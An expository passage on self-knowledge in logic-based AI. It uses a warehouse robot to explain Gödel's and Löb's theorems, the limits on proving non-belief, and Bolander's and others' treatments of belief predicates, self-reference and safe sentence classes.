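Suppose an engineer adds Peano arithmetic to the warehouse robot's four sentences so that the robot can reason about quantities in general, and adds the sentence that parcels 7 and 8 are different parcels. Call the enlarged theory T, and assume it is consistent.

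### Numbers that stand for sentences

T is about parcels, shelves and numbers. Gödel let numbers stand for sentences, so that T can also express statements about its own sentences. A text file, for example, is a long string of zeros and ones, which can be read as a single large number. Derivations are texts too, so they also have numbers.

We can then define a relation between numbers, Prf(x, y), which holds when x codes a correct derivation of the sentence with number y. A program can check whether it holds, and basic arithmetic can express any relation that a program can check. The provability formula is "there is an x such that Prf(x, y)". For a sentence p, Prov(p) is this formula applied to p's number, and it can be read as "I can derive p". Unlike the operator K, which applies to a sentence itself, Prov applies to the sentence's number.

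The robot can settle each individual case of Prf. For example, T either proves or refutes the claim that the number 5,000 codes a derivation of Fragile(8). Prov is harder because it concerns infinitely many numbers. One number that codes a derivation of p is enough to prove Prov(p), but to refute Prov(p), T would have to prove that no number does, and checking numbers one at a time never proves this for all of them.

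Gödel also needed sentences that refer to themselves, which the *diagonal lemma* provides. For any formula A(x) with one blank, one can construct a sentence D such that T proves D ↔ A(D), where the D in brackets stands for D's number. The construction takes four steps.

1. Take any formula with one blank and write the formula's own number into the blank. Call the result the formula's diagonal.
2. Consider the formula "the diagonal of formula x has property A". It has one blank, and it has a number, say b.
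3. Write b into the blank. This gives D: "the diagonal of formula b has property A".
4. The diagonal of formula b is D. So D is true exactly if D has property A.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cautions that the lemma guarantees only that D and A(D) have the same truth value. The claim that D "says of itself" that it has the property is imprecise, though it is a useful guide to the proofs.

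### The two incompleteness theorems

Apply the lemma to "I cannot derive x". The result is a sentence G for which T proves G ↔ ¬Prov(G).

If T proved G, it could also prove Prov(G), because the derivation of G can be checked within T. But from G it could also prove ¬Prov(G), which would make it inconsistent. So T does not prove G.

If T proved ¬G, it would prove Prov(G), although no derivation of G exists. A consistent theory can prove a false sentence like this, so Gödel assumed a little more than consistency. It is enough to assume that T never proves a false sentence of the form "some number passes this check". T can then neither prove nor refute G. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence for which consistency alone is enough, and this gives the *first incompleteness theorem*: any consistent theory with mechanically checkable axioms and basic arithmetic leaves some sentence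 undecided.

The logician Raymond Smullyan turned this argument into a puzzle in *Forever Undecided* (1987). On his island, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A native says to a visiting logician, "You will never believe that I am a knight." If she comes to believe that he is a knight, and notices that she believes it, she must also conclude that he lied and is a knave. If she comes to believe that he is a knave, she must believe that his statement is false, and therefore that she will believe he is a knight. Smullyan calls a reasoner stable if she believes p whenever she believes that she believes p. A stable visitor would then believe that he is both a knight and a knave. If she is consistent, stable and aware of her own beliefs, she will never decide which he is.

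According to the *second incompleteness theorem*, if T is consistent, it cannot prove the sentence ¬Prov(0 = 1), or "I cannot derive 0 = 1". This sentence, written Con(T), expresses that T is consistent, since an inconsistent theory derives everything.

The reason is that the first half of the argument about G is elementary enough for T to carry out. T can prove "if T is consistent, T cannot derive G". Since G is equivalent to "T cannot derive G", T can also prove "if T is consistent, then G". If T could prove its own consistency, it could therefore prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

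### Positive introspection comes free

To make that last argument rigorous, one needs three facts about Prov, which David Hilbert and Paul Bernays first set out in 1939 and Martin Löb later simplified:

- If T proves p, then T proves Prov(p).
- T proves Prov(p → q) → (Prov(p) → Prov(q)).
- T proves Prov(p) → Prov(Prov(p)).

The first item on this list is positive introspection in practice. The robot derives Fragile(8) in two steps from its stored sentences. It can encode those steps as a number, check that the number codes a correct derivation, and conclude Prov(Fragile(8)). The last item is the principle itself, as a theorem of T, so the designer doesn't have to add anything to the store. The proof for Peano arithmetic is long, though, taking about a dozen tedious pages according to the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency*.

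Löb used these facts to answer a question that Leon Henkin had asked in 1952. Henkin considered a sentence H that is equivalent to its own *provability*, whereas G is equivalent to its own unprovability, and asked whether T proves H. *Löb's theorem* (1955) states that if T proves Prov(p) → p, then T proves p. Since T proves Prov(H) → H, it proves H.

The proof starts from the assumption that T proves Prov(p) → p.

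1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence S such that T proves S ↔ (Prov(S) → p). Roughly, S is "if I can derive this sentence, then p".
2. If the robot could derive S, it could also derive Prov(S), and from the two together it could derive p. T can follow this reasoning with the help of the three facts, so it proves Prov(S) → Prov(p).
3. By assumption T proves Prov(p) → p. So it proves Prov(S) → p.
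4. S is equivalent to exactly that, so T proves S.
5. Since T proves S, it proves Prov(S). With step 3, it proves p.

The argument resembles an old trick for proving that Santa Claus exists, which uses the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". The trick uses truth where Löb's argument uses derivability, so it works for any conclusion and produces a paradox. Löb's argument avoids the paradox because it applies only when T proves Prov(p) → p, and for most sentences p, T does not prove this.

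### Why proved negative introspection is impossible

Let p be any sentence, and suppose T proves ¬Prov(p), "I cannot derive p". An "if-then" sentence is true when its "if" part is false, so T also proves Prov(p) → p. By Löb's theorem, T proves p. T then also proves Prov(p), which contradicts ¬Prov(p), so T is inconsistent.

A more intuitive argument gives the same result. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so if there is even one sentence that T does not prove, T is consistent. T also proves this implication. If T proved that the robot does not believe that parcel 7 is on shelf A, it would therefore also prove the robot's own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. *Autocircumscription* (Perlis, 1988) draws the consequence for AI that, under very general conditions, a consistent theory cannot prove of any sentence that it is not one of the theory's theorems.

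For three sentences about parcels, the results are as follows, assuming that T proves only truths:

| Sentence p | Does T prove p? | Does T prove "I can derive p"? | Does T prove "I cannot derive p"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel 8 is fragile | yes | yes | no |
| Parcel 7 is on shelf A | no | no | no |
| Parcel 8 is on shelf B | no, it proves the opposite | no | no |

In the bottom row, the robot can prove that parcel 8 is not on shelf B, but it cannot prove that it does not believe the parcel is there. To infer the second from the first, it would have to rule out deriving both a sentence and its negation.

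The table assumes that T proves only truths, because a robot with a consistent T could still report its own beliefs incorrectly. For example, adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic gives a consistent theory, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. But the new theory proves that it can derive 0 = 1, which it can't. A robot with this store would report that it believes 0 = 1 when it doesn't. In Smullyan's terms, it would be consistent but not stable.

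A designer who wants the robot to admit its ignorance might try to supply the missing half by adding negative introspection as an axiom: ¬Prov(p) → Prov(¬Prov(p)), for every p. An exercise in *The Unprovability of Consistency* shows why this fails. T can already prove Prov(¬Prov(p)) → Prov(p) by carrying out the argument above internally. Together with the new axiom, this gives ¬Prov(p) → Prov(p), which implies Prov(p). The robot therefore concludes that it can derive, and so believes, every sentence, including 0 = 1. Ahrenbach (2024) found that most standard logics of belief and knowledge have difficulties with reasoners who can consider self-referring sentences, and identified some logics that avoid the problem.

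This does not conflict with Levesque's logic, where both introspection principles are theorems, because the two theories describe different things. In Levesque's logic, K refers to the complete set of the robot's beliefs, which contains ¬Kp for every p that the store does not entail. If the store contains arithmetic, no program can list that set. If one could, we could decide whether the robot can derive any given p by searching for a derivation of p while waiting for ¬Kp to appear in the list. One of the two searches would always succeed, but no program can decide every such question.

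No program can correctly decide, for every sentence, whether T proves it. If one existed, T could express its verdicts with a formula B, proving B(p) whenever T proves p and ¬B(p) whenever it doesn't. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D equivalent to ¬B(D). If T does not prove D, it proves ¬B(D) and hence D. If T proves D, it proves B(D) and hence ¬D. Levesque's principles describe the correct answers to self-queries, but when the store contains arithmetic and belief means derivability from T, no program can produce all of those answers, even if it inspects the store from outside.

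### Trusting one's own beliefs

Ideally, the robot would hold that whatever it can derive is true, but Löb's theorem shows that T can prove "if I can derive p, then p" only for those p that it already proves. T can prove this sentence for "parcel 8 is fragile", but that adds nothing, since T already proves that parcel 8 is fragile. T can't prove it for "parcel 7 is on shelf A", where some assurance might be useful, because T doesn't prove that parcel 7 is on shelf A.

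Smullyan's island shows why. Suppose the visitor is what he calls conceited, meaning that she believes she never believes anything false. The native again tells her, "You will never believe that I am a knight." She reasons that if he were a knave, his statement would be false, so she would come to believe that he is a knight. Since she takes herself never to be wrong, he would then have to be a knight, which contradicts the assumption that he is a knave. She concludes that he is a knight. Her believing this makes his statement false, so he is a knave. Her assumption that she had no false beliefs led her to this one, and according to *Forever Undecided*, a more modest visitor would not have been driven into the mistake.

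Now suppose a programmer adds the trust by hand, as the axiom "if I can derive that parcel 8 is on hold, then it is on hold", where "I" refers to the whole store, including this axiom. The store proves the axiom, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that parcel 8 is on hold. It needs no other information about the parcel to do so, and the robot leaves the parcel on the shelf when it should have gone out. In autoepistemic logic, the store Lp → p has an expansion without the hold, but with Prov in place of L, the hold always follows.

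The programmer could avoid this by making "I" refer to the old store, which lacks the new sentence. If the old store proves only truths, so does the new one. The robot then trusts what the old store proves, but still has no proof that the new store is trustworthy. A system that holds degrees of belief can also be highly confident of its own consistency without proving it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is wide consensus that Gödelian arguments for human superiority over machines fail. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a human can see that G is true while the machine cannot prove it, and Roger Penrose later made a similar case. Anyone can see that G is true *if* T is consistent, but T can prove that as well. To see that G is true, the human would also have to see that T is consistent, and people have no general ability to tell whether a theory is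 consistent.

Schwarz, in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* (2025), doubts that people can reason coherently about their own mathematical beliefs. If a program could list everything that follows in Peano arithmetic from your beliefs, and that set is consistent, then by Löb's theorem the set cannot include "1 + 1 = 3 does not follow from my mathematical beliefs". Schwarz argues that this also holds for a mind that no program could imitate, as long as it has positive introspection. From this he first concluded that nobody with such a mind can consistently believe that their beliefs are consistent. A reader objected that someone can believe "my mathematical beliefs are consistent" without believing the arithmetical sentence that encodes it, and Schwarz conceded that his argument has a gap.

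Because of that gap, a designed system could harmlessly store the sentence "my beliefs are consistent", as long as no rule connects it with Prov. The robot could repeat the sentence to a user, but could not use it to derive anything about what it does not believe.

### Changing the question

The limits on T concern one meaning of "I do not believe p", and several nearby questions have exact answers.

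One of these is whether p is a *stored* belief. A program can check this, so basic arithmetic can express the check and T can prove the result either way. For example, T proves that On(8, A) is one of its axioms and that Fragile(8) is not. The robot therefore has both kinds of introspection for stored beliefs, because for each sentence it can prove the correct report of whether that sentence is stored.

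The same is true of searches with a limit. T can prove that none of the first million numbers codes a derivation of "parcel 7 is on shelf A" by checking each one. This is a bounded answer, meaning that it states how far the search went. T cannot prove that no number at all codes such a derivation.

Another option is to leave some arithmetic out. A theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication can be complete and decidable, as Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929. A theory is complete if it proves or refutes every sentence in its language, and decidable if some program can always tell whether a sentence is a theorem. Alfred Tarski showed the same for the real numbers, even with both addition and multiplication, and for Euclidean geometry. A robot could count parcels with Presburger's theory and compute their volumes with Tarski's. If the designer keeps these theories separate from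 the facts about parcels, a program can check every "no". The original store of four sentences was safe simply because the robot could check every combination.

A designer can also change the provability formula. Rosser's version counts p as derivable only if some derivation of p has a smaller number than every derivation of its negation. If T is consistent, the same sentences count as derivable as before. But T can now prove that it does not believe that parcel 8 is on shelf B, because it has a derivation of the negation and can prove that none of the finitely many smaller numbers encodes a derivation of On(8, B). Any later derivation would not count. In the same way, T can prove that it does not believe 0 = 1.

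This is less of a gain than it looks. The second incompleteness theorem follows from the three facts about Prov, so at least one of them must fail for Rosser's formula. The robot might, for example, be unable to prove in general that it believes q whenever it believes p and p → q. The new formula also doesn't let the robot prove its ignorance about parcel 7, where it has no derivation in either direction. If T proved that the robot believes neither "parcel 7 is on shelf A" nor the opposite, even in Rosser's sense, T would again have proved its own consistency in the ordinary sense. This is because an inconsistent theory derives both statements, and whichever has the earlier derivation counts as a belief in Rosser's sense.

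### A program that contains its own description

Another version of the popular claim, which doesn't involve proof, is that no finite system could contain a complete description of itself, because that description would have to include a description of the description, then a description of that, and so on without end.

Programmers refute this for fun. A *quine* is a program that prints its own complete text without reading it from a file. The following instruction does the same in English:

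> Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

An instruction can be written so that anyone who carries it out produces an exact copy of it. The text quotes only half of itself, and that half is used twice, once as an instruction to follow and once as material to copy. The text therefore doesn't need to contain a full copy of itself, which would have to contain another full copy, and so on. The proof of the diagonal lemma uses the same method when it substitutes a formula's number for the formula's own free variable.

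*Kleene's recursion theorem*, which Stephen Kleene published in 1938, generalizes the trick. If a program can do something with the text of any program, then some program can do the same with its own text. For example, an engineer who can write software that counts a program's lines, looks for a faulty rule or sends the text to an inspector can also write a program that does all this with its own text. The warehouse robot could thus hold a complete and correct description of its own rules, and read its stored sentences directly from memory.

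The robot could use its description of itself to work out what it will derive in the next thousand steps. The description also determines whether the robot will ever derive p, but there is no general method for working that out. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested in 1967 that a person might be a machine and be unable to find out which one. The robot can know which machine it is, but it cannot prove that this machine is consistent.

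### "If my store is consistent, I do not believe it"

*Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (McCarthy, 1995), a review of a book by Penrose, gives a practical example of the problem of proving non-belief. A robot is trying to determine whether it knows someone's telephone number. If it does, it can probably show this by straightforward deduction. To infer that it does *not* know the number and can't get it by reasoning, it has to get around Gödel's theorem.

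His solution, which McCarthy also adopted in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, was to borrow another of Gödel's ideas, *relative consistency*. In 1940 Gödel showed that if the other axioms of set theory are consistent, they remain so when the axiom of choice is added. The other axioms, if consistent, therefore do not refute the axiom of choice, though Gödel did not prove that they are consistent. A robot can similarly argue that if its store is consistent, a certain sentence does not follow from it. McCarthy expected the cases that matter in AI to be far simpler than Gödel's.

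Perlis worked out a method for doing this. The robot looks for a different way of reading the words in its store, under which all the axioms still come out true. If p comes out false under the new reading, the store cannot entail p. For parcel 7, the robot could try this reading:

- "x is on shelf s" means "x is parcel 8 and s is A, or x is parcel 7 and s is B".
- "x is fragile" means "x is parcel 8".

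This is situation 3 from the robot's table, written as two definitions that the robot can reason with, so all four sentences remain. But "parcel 7 is on shelf A" is false, since parcels 7 and 8 are different, and the robot concludes that it does not believe that sentence.

Perlis gives an example of the same form, which he got from McCarthy. An agent knows that Bill is seated, that Sue is not, that people stand exactly when they are not seated, and that Ronald Reagan is neither Bill nor Sue. By reading "seated" as "is Bill", the agent can show that it does not know that Reagan is seated. With a different reading, it can show that it does not know that he is standing. The agent can also use such conclusions to reason about other people. If it believes that Bill knows no more than it does about the programming language LISP, and it finds that it doesn't know some fact about LISP, it can infer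 that Bill doesn't know that fact either.

The method adds a general rule to the store that lets the robot conclude "I do not believe p" whenever it has found a suitable reading. Perlis proved that if the original store is consistent and its axioms do not mention belief, the enlarged store is consistent and everything it proves about belief is correct. The second incompleteness theorem does not rule this out, because "belief" refers to what follows from the *original* store. The robot still can't prove which sentences do not follow from the enlarged store. It may also fail to find a suitable reading where one exists, though Perlis thought the method might handle most cases that matter for common-sense reasoning.

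T can prove a conditional version of the same conclusion without any new rule. It can prove that a derivation of "parcel 7 is on shelf A" would turn, under the new reading, into a derivation of a contradiction. So T proves Con(T) → ¬Prov(On(7, A)). When a worker asks about parcel 7, the robot can therefore reply, "If my beliefs are consistent, I do not believe that it is on shelf A."

Assuming that T is consistent is not always enough to derive a correct report of non-belief. Let p be the sentence "T is inconsistent". If T proves only truths, it does not prove p, so "I do not believe p" is correct. But T cannot derive this report from Con(T). If it could, then T with Con(T) added as an axiom would prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

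### A stronger checker

The other way to get an unconditional "no" is to prove it in a different theory. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic in 1936 using a form of induction that goes beyond the whole numbers, and standard set theory proves it as well. A designer who accepts such a proof can give the robot two theories. T contains the robot's beliefs about parcels and numbers, and the robot uses a reporting theory, T plus the axiom Con(T), to answer self-queries about T. Since T proves Con(T) → ¬Prov(On(7, A)), the reporting theory proves unconditionally that T does not entail "parcel 7 is on shelf A".

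If a worker then asks what the reporting theory itself does not prove, the robot needs a third theory to answer. One can keep adding consistency axioms in this way, even infinitely many times, but no resulting theory whose axioms a program can list will prove its own consistency.

*The Unprovability of Consistency* points out that an inconsistent theory proves its own consistency, because it proves everything. So even if the robot produced such a proof, it would not help a user decide whether to trust the robot. Evidence that T is consistent has to come from elsewhere, such as Gentzen's argument for the arithmetic and one arrangement of the shelves that makes all the sentences about parcels true.

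## Self-referring sentences and the languages that keep them harmless

Bolander describes a robot that holds three facts about a black, a dotted and a white block, and that should notice it knows nothing about a striped one. Suppose it notices this and adds the sentence "I know nothing about the striped block" to its belief store. That sentence is itself knowledge about the striped block, and Bolander derives a contradiction from it in eight lines.

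Let Bel(x) mean that the robot believes the sentence named x. Let About(x, striped) mean that the word "striped" occurs in sentence x, which a program can easily check. The robot's record, N, is ∀x (About(x, striped) → ¬Bel(x)), which means "I believe no sentence about the striped block". The robot also assumes that whatever it believes is true.

1. Bel(N). The robot has recorded N.
2. Bel(N) → N. Whatever the robot believes is true.
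3. N. This follows from lines 1 and 2.
4. ∀x (About(x, striped) → ¬Bel(x)). This is N written out.
5. About(N, striped) → ¬Bel(N). Put N in place of x.
6. About(N, striped). The word "striped" occurs in N.
7. ¬Bel(N). This follows from lines 5 and 6.
8. Bel(N) ∧ ¬Bel(N). Lines 1 and 7 contradict each other.

From here the robot can derive anything, including that the striped block is on the floor and that it isn't. The designer only wanted the robot to admit its ignorance, and chose the obvious definition of "about". People run the same risk when they say "I know only two things about Malaysia", since that may be a third. Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, gives an even simpler case. If an agent with exactly two beliefs comes to believe that it has exactly two, it then has three, and the new belief is false.

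### What a predicate can say and an operator cannot

Levesque's K is a belief operator that attaches to a sentence to make a longer one, so K On(7, A) contains On(7, A). No sentence can contain itself as a shorter part, so no sentence built with K alone can be about whether the robot believes that same sentence.

The belief predicate Bel attaches to the *name* of a sentence, and Bolander uses Gödel's code numbers as names. A variable can stand for any name, including the name of the sentence that contains the variable. Line 5 above depends on this, because it puts N into N's own blank.

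Variables are also the reason for wanting a predicate. An operator needs a particular sentence after it, so it cannot express general statements about beliefs, such as these:

- "Some of my beliefs are false": ∃x (Bel(x) ∧ ¬True(x)).
- "Bill believes everything Sue believes": ∀x (Bel(Sue, x) → Bel(Bill, x)).
- "There is no sentence such that I believe both it and its negation."

Bolander describes three software agents to show why such statements are useful. Ole sends Bill and Sue to search the internet for information about cool jazz. Their reports show that Bill has visited every site Sue has, so Ole concludes that Bill knows everything Sue knows about the subject. Ole then questions only Bill and gives Sue a new task. A designer could add a special operator for "knows at least as much as", but each further notion of this kind would need its own operator and axioms. With a predicate, the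 agents can define these notions themselves.

Even so, operators remain the most common treatment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019). Bolander has no doubt that this is because three theorems make the predicate look unusable.

### Seven axioms about belief

The theorems concern seven general principles called the belief axioms. In the table, Bel(p) is short for Bel applied to the name of p, and "basic arithmetic" means ordinary logic plus a weak theory of addition and multiplication that is strong enough for Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

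| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Bel(p) → p | What the system believes is true. |
| A2 | Bel(Bel(p) → p) | The system believes A1. |
| A3 | Bel(p), if basic arithmetic proves p | The system believes basic arithmetic. |
| A4 | Bel(p → q) → (Bel(p) → Bel(q)) | The system believes what follows from its beliefs by modus ponens. |
| A5 | ¬(Bel(p) ∧ Bel(¬p)) | The system never believes both a sentence and its negation. |
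| A6 | Bel(p) → Bel(Bel(p)) | Positive introspection. |
| A7 | ¬Bel(p) → Bel(¬Bel(p)) | Negative introspection. |

A1 fits knowledge better than belief, because the warehouse robot violates it as soon as somebody moves parcel 8 without telling the robot. The others are reasonable for either. A robot needs some of them to reason about its beliefs at all. Without A4, for example, it could believe both p and p → q and have no way to conclude that it believes q.

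Each of the following combinations is inconsistent when added to basic arithmetic:

- A1 to A4, as Richard Montague showed in 1963.
- A2 to A6, as Richmond Thomason showed in 1980.
- A3 to A7, as Bolander showed in the thesis.

### The knower sentence

All three proofs use a knower sentence, β, which is equivalent to "the system does not believe this sentence". The diagonal lemma, which Gödel's theorems also use, guarantees a β for which basic arithmetic proves β ↔ ¬Bel(β).

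David Kaplan and Montague had described the paradox behind it in 1960. Bolander's version uses the sentence "Mr. X does not know this sentence." Suppose Mr. X knows it. Nobody can know a falsehood, so the sentence is true, and therefore he does not know it. This contradiction shows that Mr. X does not know the sentence. But that is what the sentence says, so we have proved it. Mr. X can follow the proof too, so he does know it. Mr. Y can know the sentence without contradiction because it isn't about him.

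The proof of Montague's theorem formalizes this story. It makes the argument twice, first as reasoning about the robot and then as the robot's own reasoning. The first pass uses A1, and the second needs A2, because the robot cannot use the principle that its beliefs are true unless it believes that principle.

Thomason's theorem shows that the problem remains even if we drop A1 on the grounds that real robots have false beliefs. By A2, the robot still trusts its own beliefs, so it can go wrong in much the same way as Smullyan's conceited visitor. It can reason as follows: "If I believed β, β would be true, and then I would not believe it. So I do not believe β. But β is the claim that I do not believe β, so β is true." It now believes β, and it also believes that it does not believe β. By A6 it must believe that it does believe β, but under A5 it cannot hold both of those beliefs about itself.

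### Perfect introspection is inconsistent

A more modest robot, with neither A1 nor A2, does not claim that its beliefs are true and may well suspect that some are not. Bolander's theorem shows that even this robot cannot have both kinds of introspection.

1. Basic arithmetic proves β → ¬Bel(β). By A3, the robot believes this.
2. So if the robot believes β, it also believes ¬Bel(β), by A4.
3. If the robot believes β, it believes Bel(β), by A6.
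4. By steps 2 and 3, a robot that believed β would believe both Bel(β) and its negation. A5 rules this out, so the robot does not believe β.
5. By A7, the robot believes that it does not believe β.
6. Basic arithmetic also proves ¬Bel(β) → β. By A3, the robot believes this.
7. From steps 5 and 6, the robot believes β, by A4. This contradicts step 4.

More computing power would not help, because in a language with a belief predicate and arithmetic, no set of sentences, listable or not, satisfies A3 to A7 for every sentence. In Levesque's logic, by contrast, a complete set of beliefs with perfect introspection exists even when no program can list it.

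A designer who wants the predicate must therefore give something up. A useful test is to show the warehouse robot the knower sentence and ask, "Do you believe this sentence?" The robot answers yes if its store derives Bel(β), no if it derives ¬Bel(β), and "my store does not settle that" if it derives neither.

### Dropping an axiom

Removing any one of the five axioms makes the others consistent, but the robots that result are very different.

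| Axiom dropped | What the remaining axioms imply | "Do you believe this very sentence?" |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | The robot need not believe any logic or arithmetic, so it may not notice what β amounts to. | not settled |
| A4 | The robot need not combine its beliefs, so it may never get from "I do not believe β" to β. | not settled |
| A5 | The robot believes β, and every other sentence too. | yes |
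| A6 | The robot believes β, and also believes that it does not. | yes |
| A7 | The robot does not believe β, and does not believe that it does not. | no |

Without A5, the robot answers yes to every self-query, so its answers are worthless. It is wrong about one of its beliefs if A6 is dropped instead. Dropping A4 is close to restricting belief to stored sentences. A robot that believes only what it has stored can look for β, fail to find it, and record "I do not believe β" without concluding that β is true.

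Gödel's theorems are already an obstacle to negative introspection for derivable belief, so dropping A7 looks like the natural choice. Steps 1 to 4 of the proof remain valid without it, so the robot derives ¬Bel(β) and answers no when asked whether it believes β. But ¬Bel(β) is equivalent to β, so the robot has also derived β, and its answer is wrong if "believe" means derivable belief. Bel now covers less than the robot can derive. Adding the rule "whenever you derive a sentence, conclude that you believe it" would close this gap but bring back the contradiction.

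The other, practical drawback is that giving up A7 removes the axiom behind reports like "I do not know where parcel 7 is, and I am aware of that", which were the main reason for wanting introspection. It seems wasteful to give up the axiom for every sentence because a few strange ones cause trouble.

### Going back to the operator

If the language uses an operator instead of the predicate, the robot can keep A1 to A7 in their operator form, at least where A1 is acceptable. This language has no knower sentence. A worker can still ask, "Do you believe this very sentence?", but nobody can translate it into a query, so the robot should reply, "I cannot represent that question."

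The operator is enough for the robot to find that it does not know where the striped block is. The robot checks whether there is any place where it knows the block to be, finds none, and asks the user. But the operator does not let it record in one sentence that it knows nothing about the block. It would have to mention each relation separately, saying that it does not know what the block is on, what is on the block, what colour it is next to, and so on.

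Perlis objects that operators are safe only because the language around them is so limited. People constantly talk about the wording of sentences and what would happen if it changed. In one of his examples, a listener tells a speaker that the message would have been clear if it had called the visitor "John" instead of "Mr. Smith". A robot that could not follow this remark would be poor at conversation. To follow it, the robot needs names for sentences, a way to describe the result of replacing one expression with another, and a way to assert that result.

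With these additions, the operator no longer offers protection. The richer language can describe the substitution that the diagonal lemma depends on. If it can also express "the sentence with this name holds", putting K in front of that phrase makes it act as a belief predicate. The robot can then once again form a sentence equivalent to "I do not believe this sentence". Perlis concludes that operator logics are "on no firmer ground" than predicate ones once both have the same means of self-reference. Bolander accepts this and cites similar results by Nicholas Asher and Hans Kamp and by Patrick Grim.

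The objection matters more for some robots than others. A robot that answers only questions about parcels doesn't need sentences about sentences, so the operator is a sound choice. If the robot must also track what drivers have said, correct their wording and decide which statements to believe, its designer will soon want to add quotation and should then expect the paradox.

### Limiting the axioms to safe sentences

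Another approach keeps the predicate and lets the robot write down any sentence it likes, including the knower sentence, but applies the belief axioms only to sentences from a safe class. Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque took this route in 1988 with the *regular* sentences. The class is built up in three ways:

- Any basic formula that does not contain Bel is regular.
- Combining regular formulas with "and", "not" and "for every" gives a regular formula.
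- If p is regular, so is Bel(p).

In a regular sentence, Bel therefore applies only to the name of a particular regular sentence, never to a variable. "I believe that I do not believe that the striped block is on the white one" is regular, but the robot's troublesome record N is not, because it contains Bel(x).

Des Rivières and Levesque proved that A1 to A4 are consistent if they apply only to regular sentences, and that A2 to A6 are too. Bolander notes that their construction also covers the other combinations, so the robot can have perfect introspection about all regular sentences. (A7 alone doesn't tell it what it fails to believe. The robot still has to find out, for instance by searching its store, that it does not believe parcel 7 is on shelf A. A7 then lets it believe that it doesn't.)

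This robot should answer "my store does not settle that" when asked about the knower sentence. β is not regular, so no belief axiom applies to it, and the store would remain consistent if either Bel(β) or ¬Bel(β) were added.

The restriction is severe. Regular sentences can express only what an operator could express, so the robot can now write "some of my beliefs are false" but cannot use the axioms to reason about it. Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus tried to remedy this in 1998. Their language adds a second kind of variable, which ranges over sentences, and a predicate P meant to pick out the sentences it may stand for. The language can express, for example, that a system says only what it takes to be true. They proved that A1 to A4 remain consistent for this wider class, as do A2 to A6. The plain knower sentence is still outside the class, so the robot gives the same answer as before.

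Bolander points out that the axioms behind this result don't guarantee that P picks out any sentences. If it picks out none, "the system says only what it takes to be true" holds whatever the system says, and the consistency proof is little more than a repetition of the earlier one. Morreau and Kraus did not intend P to be empty, and it is not empty in the model they constructed, but a robot using their axioms could not rule out an empty P.

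### Tracing what a sentence refers to

Bolander looks for a larger safe class by drawing a map of which sentences refer to which. In this *dependency graph*, every sentence is a point, and arrows lead from it to other sentences:

- from "p and q" to p and to q
- from "not p" to p
- from "for every x, ..." to each sentence that results from putting a name in place of x
- from Bel(p) to p

A sentence is self-referring if one can start from it, follow the arrows and return to it. The record N is self-referring, because the following path leads from N back to N:

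N → "if N is about the striped block, I do not believe N" → "I do not believe N" → "I believe N" → N

Arrows of the first three kinds always lead to a sentence with fewer logical words, so a path made only of these must end, and every loop must include a belief arrow. A belief arrow, which starts from Bel(p), can lead to a far more complicated sentence because Bel(p) contains only p's name.

The axioms are consistent if they apply only to a class of sentences in which every path ends. The proof starts at the ends of the paths, with sentences such as "the striped block is on the floor", and gives each a truth value. It then works backwards along the arrows, giving each Bel(p) the same value as p. The result is an imaginary robot that believes every true sentence in the class and no false one. No real robot is like that, but one possible case in which all seven axioms hold is enough to prove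 that they don't contradict each other.

This method alone does not work for general statements about belief. A sentence that begins "for every x" leads to infinitely many sentences, usually including itself. Bolander therefore removes the arrows that make no difference to a sentence's truth. For example, if N is not a sentence about parcels, then "if N is a sentence about parcels, I do not believe N" is true whether or not the robot believes N, so the arrow to "I believe N" can be removed.

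The sentences in the resulting class are called *protected*. In them, Bel(x) may occur only inside a guarded statement of the form "for every x, if x is one of *these* sentences, then ...", where *these* sentences are all regular. Bolander's main theorem is that any combination of the belief axioms is consistent for protected sentences. "None of my regular beliefs contradict each other" and "Bill knows every regular sentence about cool jazz that Sue knows" are both protected.

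The knower sentence is not protected, because its guard picks out the knower sentence itself, which is not regular. This robot too has to reply that its store does not settle the question. It could explain, "That sentence is outside the class for which I can reason about my beliefs."

### Repairing "about"

The striped block example shows how much care it takes to restrict self-reference. Bolander first limits the robot's record to *objective* sentences, those that do not contain Bel, so that it reads "I believe no objective sentence about the striped block." This record itself contains Bel, so it no longer applies to itself, and the eight-line proof fails at line 5.

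But the record is still false, because the robot believes "The striped block is on the floor or it is not on the floor". This sentence is objective and about the striped block, and the robot believes it by A3 because ordinary logic proves it. Bolander therefore limits the record further, to basic sentences and their negations. The robot now records that it believes no such objective sentence about the striped block, such as "the striped block is on the floor" or "the black block is not on the striped block". The new record is a protected sentence.

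Even this version allows some unwanted beliefs. "The striped block is the striped block" is a basic sentence without Bel, and logic proves it, so the robot believes it by A3. General rules in the store can cause the same trouble. For example, a robot that believes nothing can be on top of itself can derive the simple, objective but useless belief that the striped block is not on the striped block. Bolander's theorem guarantees only that applying the axioms to the record creates no paradox. The record can still be false of a particular robot, and a robot that adds a false record of its own beliefs to its store may contradict itself for that reason alone.

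A designer would do better to have the robot name the information it needs. The sentence "There is no place where I believe the striped block to be" is true, and the robot needs nothing more to ask the user where the block is.

Some consistent collections of axiom instances are maximal, meaning that adding any further instance would produce a contradiction. Vann McGee showed in 1992 that no program can list the axioms of such a collection, so a designer can't wait for someone to find the best possible class. Bolander advises choosing a class that covers what the robot needs to say.

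### A third value

In 1975, Saul Kripke proposed a different treatment for the word "true", in which sentences that depend on themselves get no truth value. The method starts with every sentence about truth undecided and fills in values in repeated passes, until a pass changes nothing. A negation gets a value once the sentence it negates has one. "p and q" is false as soon as either part is false, and true once both parts are true.

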